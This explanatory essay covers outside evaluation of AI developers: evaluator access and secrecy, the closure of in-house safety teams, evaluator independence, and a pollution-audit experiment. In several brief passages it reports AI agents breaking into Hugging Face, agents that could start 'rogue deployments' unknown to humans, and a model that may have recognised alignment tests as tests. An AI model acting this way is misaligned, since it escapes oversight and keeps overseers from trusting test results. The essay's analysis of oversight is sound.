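Apollo suggests smaller first steps for companies that aren't ready to trust an evaluator with a whole training run. If two checkpoints are close together but behave very differently, the company could share only the training data used between them. The company could also let evaluators practise on an old run, whose secrets are less valuable. Or evaluators could send instructions for an AI grader to search the data, and the company could return only the scores. This last method exposes the least, but evaluators would probably still need to read some raw data to learn whether their instructions worked.

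Customers' information needs separate protection because the people in the records never agreed to let an evaluator read them. Even the Forum's letter makes an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. An evaluator could therefore have full access to the chatbot's workings and still not see the conversations in which patients got bad advice.

### Protecting the evaluator's secrets

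Evaluators also need to keep their tests private. If the nurse gives the chatbot's maker her 200 emergencies in advance, the company can train the chatbot on them until it passes. The chatbot would then do well on her test but could still give bad advice about other emergencies. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that an evaluation arrangement has to protect both the developer's system and the evaluator's private tests.

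Some private tests are expensive to replace. One evaluator told Axios that his team would have to buy information about serious unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to test responsibly whether a model could exploit them. The team would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Evaluators may not be free to share other tests at all. A government tester, for example, could hardly give a developer classified questions to run on its own. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data.

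If the developer runs an outside evaluator's test, it sees the questions and has to run the evaluator's code on its own systems. If the evaluator instead sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer can still record them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also treat remote evaluation as a security problem for both the developer and the evaluator.

Secure enclaves, sealed-off parts of a computer, could run the nurse's questions against the chatbot without showing her the model or showing the company her questions. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, let a company prove it ran a computation correctly without revealing the private data involved. For example, it could prove that the model it tested for the nurse is the one its customers use, while keeping the weights secret.

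In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues judged that such tools were still too inefficient for very large computations and too burdensome to use reliably at scale. Enclaves, for instance, required everyone involved to be online at the same time. Neither method keeps confidential what an evaluator learns by talking to an engineer, so companies that allow these conversations will still depend on confidentiality agreements.

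## What has happened to in-house ethics and safety teams

A company's own reviewers have the access that outsiders must negotiate for, but keep it only as long as the company employs them. Since 2020, several of the largest AI developers have dismissed prominent reviewers or broken up whole teams.

### The record from 2020 to 2026

| Date | Company and team | What the company did | Reason it gave |
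|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Google, Ethical AI | Parted with Timnit Gebru, the team's co-lead | It said she had resigned, which she disputes |
| February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | Dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the other co-lead | Breaches of its conduct and security rules, including taking confidential documents |
| November 2022 | Twitter, machine learning ethics | Laid off most of the team | The company was losing over $4 million a day, according to its new owner, Elon Musk |
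| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Laid off the last seven members | Part of 10,000 job cuts; other staff would continue the work |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Moved most members to its generative AI group | They would be closer to the products |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Dissolved the team after both its leaders left | It would integrate the work more deeply into its research |
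| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Dissolved the team when its leader left | None for the closure; it said it supported his decision to leave |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Moved its six or seven members to other teams | Routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Disbanded the team, according to the Financial Times | OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team |

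These cases differ in seriousness. Twitter was cutting about half of all its jobs, so the loss of its ethics team is weak evidence of Musk's view of ethics work in particular. OpenAI's Mission Alignment team mostly explained the company's mission to staff and the public, so closing it probably removed little testing. Google lost both leaders of its Ethical AI team but kept the team, and in 2021 it announced plans to double its responsible-AI research staff to 200.

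Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all said the work would continue elsewhere in the company. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes this as a pattern. Executives lose interest in a team and gradually cut its funding, and some of its members speak out. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says its work is now everyone's responsibility.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft cut it to seven and moved most of the others to different jobs. An executive told the team that more of the work would happen inside product teams, and that top management was pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. Five months later, Microsoft laid off the remaining seven. But it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and in May 2023 it said that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, just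 over a third of them full time. Outsiders couldn't tell how much of the closed team's work these employees did.

OpenAI's Superalignment team was supposed to find ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the company's computing resources. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned, he said it had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman (2024), in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, replied for the company that it would continue safety research targeting different timescales, and that nobody had a proven playbook for developing such systems.

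Many of the people who were supposed to continue this research soon left. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, took over the alignment work in May 2024 and resigned in August. That month, Fortune (2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that the staff working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Kokotajlo is a critic of the company and his figures are rough, but they are better evidence than a promise to integrate the work.

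Some people who leave these teams continue to review AI from outside. Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes as working on policies to help both the company and society. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that Brundage wrote he could be "more effective externally". He also objected to limits on what he could publish, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. He later became the first author of the proposal for four levels of AI auditing. His move gave outside research an experienced organiser, but OpenAI also lost his colleague Rosie Campbell, who resigned soon afterwards, partly because of his exit and the team's closure. She told colleagues she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of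 the past year (Futurism).

### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had closed its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

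The two accounts describe much the same arrangement. The newspaper, which has not withdrawn its report, also said that OpenAI had assigned subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. Nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ mainly on whether three leaders who share a manager still count as a team.

The difference could matter for a risk that crosses subjects. If a model could break into a laboratory's network and use what it found to help someone make a toxin, the cybersecurity and biology leaders might each see only half of the danger. Jain could connect the two findings, but only if both leaders reported them to her. A single team might have connected them in its weekly meeting.

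The reporting line above Jain had also changed in July, when OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Stan notes that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Such a leader can quickly assign researchers to a safety problem, but also has research goals that a safety objection might delay. The heads of these teams have also changed often, as Gizmodo points out.

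### The firings of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, identifies them as Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's separate investigation.

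OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had all mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, which it did not specify. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

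Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

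In a joint letter on 8 October, they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to a news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before he shared them.

OpenAI's account and Korbak's could both be largely true. He may have lost his job for communicating with METR, and OpenAI may sincerely believe that he broke a confidentiality rule in doing so. An outsider would need to know what he shared and which rule applied to judge whether the firing was fair. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment and left OpenAI in July, made a similar point. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he doesn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he thinks the type of information matters greatly in judging such a damaging step.

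Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, the way it did so may affect outside review. METR's investigators had depended on conversations with OpenAI researchers. An employee who has seen a security guard walk METR's contact out of the building, and doesn't know exactly what the contact did wrong, will probably answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their firings to justify ending its work with METR or limiting evaluators' access. OpenAI has not ended that work, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November. It does limit evaluators to talking with employees it has approved in advance, but we don't know whether it would have set that rule without the firings.

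### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* two days after the news of the firings. According to 凤凰网, he had led the drafting of the company's current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model releases. He was therefore responsible for many of the documents outsiders rely on.

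Robinson's essay is more about how OpenAI works than about any one decision. The company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Robinson argues that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but says that a company rushing from one launch to the next can't take enough care.

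A former OpenAI employee wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants and adopt "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Redundancy is meant to ensure that one person's mistake isn't enough to cause a disaster. He writes that AI companies don't know how to do this, "but other people do".

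A company that closes its fairness team because outsiders now test the product gives up a second layer of review, and it loses most where the two groups would have looked for different things. Suppose the health chatbot's fairness lead misses one serious fault in ten, and so does an outside tester. If they miss faults for unrelated reasons, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if both use the same test questions, all in standard English, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the second check adds little.

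Nuclear engineers have spent decades studying how reactors fail. AI developers know much less about how their systems fail, and some of what they do know comes from watching people use those systems. This is the best argument for trial and error, though it supports small, reversible trials better than large ones.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, adds that OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that same week because it had failed the company's safety tests. So at least one internal check still worked at OpenAI, even though it has the most closures in the table.

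### How much ethics staff can change

A team can survive for years without having much effect on products. Two interview studies looked at whether ethics staff could get their companies to act on what they found.

Sanna Ali and three co-authors used 25 interviews in 2023 to study how ethics staff got work done at companies with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Senior leaders announced principles, but product teams made the decisions and could ignore those principles. Ethics staff had to persuade one product manager after another to accept a review. Managers sometimes refused to delay a launch, and some expected a fairness fix to reduce the time people spent on the product.

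Stanford HAI also describes a better arrangement at some of these companies, in which the product team fills in an impact assessment early in development and the ethics team reviews it. If the product has a sensitive use, such as bail decisions, and could treat some groups unfairly, ethics staff work on it from start to finish. Ali favours this approach but warns that product teams may learn to give whatever answers are easiest.

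For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who had worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Half were at social media companies and half at companies that sell mainly to other businesses. The interviewees could usually find and measure a problem, but they had much less control over whether anyone fixed it. One, brought in before a major launch, learned that the product would ship in three months and that "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

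Legal risk was the most effective argument. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would override any amount of disagreement from executives. Ethics staff also presented faults as product defects, which worked best when the faults affected many users. During a public crisis, they briefly gained much more control. They would struggle to use any of these routes to fix the health chatbot's dialect gap if it affected a small share of users, broke no clear law and had not yet been reported in the press.

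Some companies did have reviews that worked, with checks at several points and named people who had to approve each stage. Senior leaders read the documents closely enough to flag results that looked cherry-picked, and ethics staff could require essential changes before release. Both studies are small and cover ethics staff rather than teams that test for catastrophic risks. Ahlawat and colleagues did their interviews between February and July 2023, during a wave of layoffs in which several interviewees lost their jobs, so teams may have had more influence in years with fewer layoffs.

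Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that outside researchers and auditors could do similar work if they had enough access to a company's data, models and systems. Their own results give a reason for caution, because the main problem for the ethics staff was a lack of authority. Product teams sometimes withheld information from the staff, who still had more access than most outsiders get. Outsiders with the same access would still have to persuade the same product managers.

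Outside methods also need adapting. Interviewees complained that much academic research on fairness assumes a company knows its users' race or gender, when often it doesn't. One social media team solved this by measuring how much service quality varied between individual users, regardless of group. The health chatbot's engineers might have to adapt a published dialect test in a similar way if they had no record of which patients wrote in dialect.

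### Separate teams and distributed staff

Companies that break up a central team often say that its members will do more good inside product teams. Interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues partly support this. One member of a separate team said it had engineers, designers and managers "but we didn't have a product", so they had to find products to work on. Teams inside engineering or product groups learned about plans earlier. Some built fairness measurements into the software that engineers already used to compare versions of a product, so every team saw the results without asking for a review.

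A reviewer in the chatbot's search team would probably know, without interviewing anyone, that colleagues had written all the test questions, and could help fix the fault the same afternoon.

But that reviewer's manager probably has a launch date to meet. Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams acting without ethics staff sometimes chose superficial fixes, which the ethics staff then had to replace. One company added a list of blocked words before publicly demonstrating new products, and the list broke other systems. Staff assigned to one product may also miss a fault that affects several.

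A central team doesn't guarantee that anyone will connect the warning signs. Even by the Financial Times' account, OpenAI still had its Preparedness team when early signs of the Hugging Face attack didn't reach the people who needed them.

At the companies with the best reviews in Ahlawat and colleagues' study, product teams prepared the documents and made the fixes, while the people responsible for approval could demand changes. Moving staff into product teams is therefore a reasonable reform if someone outside those teams keeps that power. If nobody does, the company has probably weakened its review, even if it hasn't cut any reviewers.

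### Telling reassignment from loss

Evidence about headcount, reporting lines and the power to delay a release would help an outsider decide whether a company has reassigned its reviewers or lost them.

A useful headcount would compare the number of people reviewing systems before the change and a year later, because reassigned staff may resign after the announcement. It would also include the hours they spend on review. If Meta moved ten full-time reviewers to its generative AI group and each now spent one day a week on review, the company could truthfully say that all ten were still doing the work, even though they would be spending 80% less time on it.

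The most important fact about a reporting line is whether reviewers can take an objection to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. A fairness lead whose pay and promotion depend on a chatbot's product manager has a reason to describe the chatbot's weaker performance in some dialects as minor. A lead who reports to a separate head of safety has less reason to, though that person may in turn report to someone with research or product goals.

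The power to delay a release matters most but is the hardest to observe. A policy may allow reviewers to stop a launch even if they never do. Better evidence would be a list of the launches that reviewers delayed or changed, and those where managers overruled them. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a product exceeds the company's limit for bias and gets approved anyway. An embedded evaluator could ask to see that count to help check whether the company's own reviewers still have any influence. The list would include the shelved Astra launch and OpenAI's pauses in training in August and September 2026.

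The record of closures can't show how often in-house teams fail, because it leaves out the teams that survived. A team that quietly reviews products for another year doesn't make the news. Nine closures would be alarming if large developers had created 12 such teams since 2018, but much less so if they had created 90. Google's responsible-AI group, Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and the release reviews that Ahlawat and colleagues describe all outlasted at least some of the closures in the table. But the table shows that a company can remove its own reviewers quickly and for almost any reason, even after publicly promising them a fifth of its computing power.

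## How independent outside evaluators are

OpenAI fired the employee who was METR's technical contact, but it cannot fire anyone at METR, which is an outside evaluator. A company can still influence outside evaluators through payment, job offers, future access and control over what they publish. The evaluators' donors may also own part of the company.

The computational social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that these ties are too close for the public to trust. He was responding to the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, which called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman found the same people and donors behind many of the Forum's twelve member organisations.

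METR has made only modest claims about its role, and once clarified that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. Others describe its work in stronger terms. Brundage and colleagues count one of its reviews among the first AI audits, and Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Readers who think of METR as an auditor will expect it to be as independent as one.

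### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The company under evaluation must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, such as shares in the company, and state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

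SecureBio, a Forum member that tests whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, helped write AEF-1 and has described how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters, and says in its public report if its access was too limited. It accepts no funding that depends on the results, and it decides on the methods, analysis and wording. A developer may ask it to remove confidential business information, but cannot remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

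People involved with the Forum sent AEF-1 to Bak-Coleman after his first article, but it did not reassure him. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he complains that AEF-1 ignores the large literature on conflicts of interest. About a third of its 39 references are to the Forum members' own work. It is also long, while the policy that medical journal editors use fits on about a page. His more serious criticism is that AEF-1 leaves loopholes that other fields closed long ago.

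### Who pays

METR took no payment from Anthropic for assessing how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic did provide free tokens, the units developers use to charge for model use, and METR used them mostly to analyse data. METR also lists tokens from other companies, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Donors recently committed $71 million to METR, so it could probably buy its own tokens if a company stopped providing them.

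SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it discloses which ones pay. A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to report a favorable one, but an evaluator that hopes for another contract next year still has a reason not to displease the company.

An evaluator's other business with the company can matter more than its fee for the evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out evaluators who have significant commercial dealings with the developer. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. One of Anthropic's evaluators, Accenture, is also a commercial partner that helps its clients adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year and hardly depends on Anthropic, so it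 may well meet Anthropic's criteria, but it would have trouble meeting the Forum's.

The best evidence that sponsors affect findings comes from medicine, and Bak-Coleman links to a Cochrane review of it. In the 2017 version, Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. This is a reason to worry about evaluators whom developers pay, but it has little bearing on METR, which gets its money from donors.

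### Donors with shares in AI companies

Bak-Coleman objects that some donors have invested in the companies under evaluation. He compares this to a hypothetical charity, funded by investors in BP and Shell, that supports the organisations inspecting those companies. Few people would call those inspectors independent just because the money had passed through a charity.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, is one such donor. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large supporter of AI safety work. They have since moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle. Bak-Coleman expects this reply and thinks it misses the point, because he is criticising the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever any one donor intends. He is partly right about the structure, because although Moskovitz can no longer get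 richer from those shares, the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Bak-Coleman maps who has funded and employed whom in a diagram, but he doesn't show that a donor has ever changed an evaluator's findings. He built the diagram with extensive help from AI and asks readers to correct it. The direction of any bias is also unclear. Many of these donors give money because they fear an AI catastrophe, so an evaluator who depends on them might hesitate to publish a reassuring report. That would also be a conflict of interest, but it would be unlikely to favour the companies.

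Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The Forum could easily require evaluators to list their largest donors and any stakes those donors are known to hold in the developer or its competitors, which would at least let readers judge how independent an evaluator is.

### Past and future jobs

One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company. On AEF-1's checklist, evaluators state whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. METR truthfully answered "No". Bak-Coleman points out that the same answer would be true of someone who had left the company last month or had a signed offer to start there next month. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

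Bak-Coleman learned about the job talks from METR's own report. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that the employee had received and declined an offer, and that a colleague without the conflict had reviewed the employee's work. AEF-1's specific question did not cover the conflict, so a less scrupulous evaluator could have answered "No" without disclosing it.

Review by a colleague is a partial remedy, because a colleague can spot a conclusion that the data don't support but may not notice a question that the employee avoided asking in an interview. Taking the employee off the project would have been safer, but it would have significantly reduced a team that amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks.

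METR's disclosure looks weaker in another of Bak-Coleman's examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI and three other companies. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't include his recent job at OpenAI. Cunningham had written about the move on his own website, but a reader of the report would have had to think to look there.

Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could persuade people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. The subjects differ, so the conflict is fairly mild, though PNAS would expect an author to declare it if it fell within 48 months.

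Goodfire, one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but doesn't bar Goodfire from the work. The panels of heart specialists who write American treatment guidelines follow a stricter rule, under which a member with ties to a competing manufacturer can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Goodfire's findings will also go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and the conflict would be more serious if it were publishing a comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic.

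Personal ties are harder to cover with a checklist. Gyges quotes METR as saying that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants, who can't normally audit people they have lived with or dated. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who has given his shares in a company to his sister, who still works there and offers him a job during the evaluation. Bak-Coleman says no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch this.

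The usual defence of evaluators' ties to the industry is that few people without such ties have the necessary skills. Companies hire most new AI PhDs, and evaluators can learn much of what they need to know about training a leading model only by working on one. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. An evaluation organisation that refused to hire former AI company staff would be more independent but probably worse at finding problems.

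This defence works for past jobs that the evaluator discloses, but not for future ones. An expert who used to work at Anthropic has knowledge that METR needs, but METR gains nothing from that expert negotiating to go back. METR could require staff to leave an assessment when they start talking to the company about a job, and to wait a year before joining it, as some American bank examiners must.

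### The need to be invited back

An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a company still needs the company's permission to examine its unreleased models. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this dependence. METR openly describes the effects in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

None of the four companies METR assessed could veto its report, so METR had formal editorial control. It still made concessions, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also let any company withdraw without publicity until that company approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth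 company started the exercise and withdrew after seeing its results.

METR stands by its unflattering conclusions. It found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's wish to stay on good terms with the companies seems to have affected the details it published more than its conclusions, though only METR and the companies know what it left out.

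When Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from its November assessment, METR noted that its own willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

The nurse who tests the health chatbot doesn't have this problem, because she needs only an ordinary account and can publish whatever she finds. She is more independent than METR partly because she sees far less.

### Making disagreement visible

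A company usually sees an outside report before the public does. If it then corrects a mistake in its own documents, later readers won't learn that the evaluator caught it. METR addressed this problem in early 2026, when it reviewed two Anthropic reports on the risks of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote two versions of each review, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's revisions.

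In one of the reports, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's own tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the survey could not distinguish an employee who thought the chance was 1% from one who thought it was 45%.

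Five of the 16 employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an updated version that leaves out an earlier objection because Anthropic was expected to correct the problem it raised. An appendix lists what METR removed and why. METR published both versions and recommends that people read the original. Comparing them shows that an outsider's objection led to a correction.

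In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show it. METR thought the employee survey's answers were too coarse, that its title and wording might nudge employees towards low estimates, and that they might have felt some pressure when Anthropic followed up. It agreed with the conclusion largely because of its own tests and because there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field in months of public use.

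METR reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's report about the risk of sabotage by the same model, agreeing that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main concern was that the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. METR was again more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that isn't available for a model that a company uses only internally.

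Evaluators can report disagreements more easily than redactions, because they can't describe missing evidence without revealing some of it. It helps if they see a document both with and without its redactions. Anthropic shared both versions of its drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR knew what the public would not see.

The same method exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic stated in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have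 told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but an outsider who read only the public version would have had no reason to question it.

These reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company could have vetoed the review of its research-automation report, and it supplied the private documents and the summaries of its conversations with employees. It made no redactions to that review. METR said the practices in its 2025 review would not be robust against a developer trying to game them.

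### University researchers and industry money

Academics may also be open to industry influence, even though universities pay their salaries and many of them study open models. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies paid for academic work partly to look responsible and partly to find scientists whose views suited them. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies can get similar benefits and can also influence which questions academics choose to study.

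Researchers looked up the funding of computer science faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could determine had received money from a large technology company at some point.

This measures how many academics could be influenced, not how many have changed a finding. Any influence may mainly affect which subjects academics choose, where it is hard to detect. A professor who gets a company grant to make models faster spends the next three years on that instead of on dialect gaps, without having to hide any findings. Strauss and colleagues found that academics pay more attention than companies to medicine and misinformation, so industry money hasn't made the two agendas identical. But their sample can't show what the academics would have studied without that money.

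Universities could reduce the pressure by disclosing grants and by accepting company money only into a fund that the donor doesn't control. An experiment on pollution inspections in India included a similar funding arrangement, and it remains the best test of whether changing who pays an auditor changes what the auditor reports.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires industrial plants that could pollute heavily to have an outside audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor measured the plant's emissions and sent the results to the state's pollution regulator, which could fine a plant or close it. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

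In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe how they worked with the regulator to change this arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made several changes:

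- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

The researchers also had engineers take measurements at plants under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors had picked a number that would pass.

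Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

In response, the plants cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest emissions, which had the most to fear once the regulator received accurate readings.

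### What carries over to AI

The experiment is good evidence that auditors slant their reports in a company's favour when that company chooses and pays them. AI developers don't usually pay METR, but they do choose their evaluators. If one of the four organisations evaluating OpenAI writes a harsh report, OpenAI can choose a different one the next year, as a plant in Gujarat could with its auditor.

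Nobody has shown that AI evaluators file false reports like those in Gujarat, and METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that METR doesn't. But Gujarat's regulator needed a second set of measurements, beyond the auditors' reports, to learn how bad its audit system was, and AI evaluators' results are rarely checked this way.

Parts of the reform would be hard to copy for AI. Random assignment works when there are many auditors who can all do the same job. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer, and they have different skills, so random assignment might send biosecurity experts to look for scheming. Audits would also be harder to check. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against a fixed legal limit, whereas there is no agreed limit for how much AI may speed up a company's research. A second evaluator could rerun METR's tests on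 a saved checkpoint, but couldn't recreate fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff.

The experiment also can't show which change mattered most, because the plants in the new system got random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. Paying AI evaluators from a central pool might achieve little if nobody checks their work. The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator with the power to punish.

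Two proposals would fund AI evaluators centrally. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a common fund that developers would pay into. Its model is Germany's TÜV, a group of inspection bodies that began by checking steam boilers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an institution that would both accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims still rely on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies chose.

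A common fund would let an evaluator publish a harsh report without losing its income, but it would not guarantee the evaluator further access. If OpenAI could still turn away whomever the fund sent, evaluators would have nearly the same reason as before to stay on good terms with it, so the fund or the clearinghouse would also need the right to decide who gets access.

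## When a finding changes a product

An accurate report from an independent evaluator doesn't help users until someone at the company acts on it. In a handful of cases, the oldest of which is also the best measured, the public record shows who found a problem, who could fix it, and what the company did.

### Naming the companies whose software misread faces

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sold its software as Face++. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when the paper came out, so the study was not strictly external research on Microsoft, but it needed only the access that any customer could buy.

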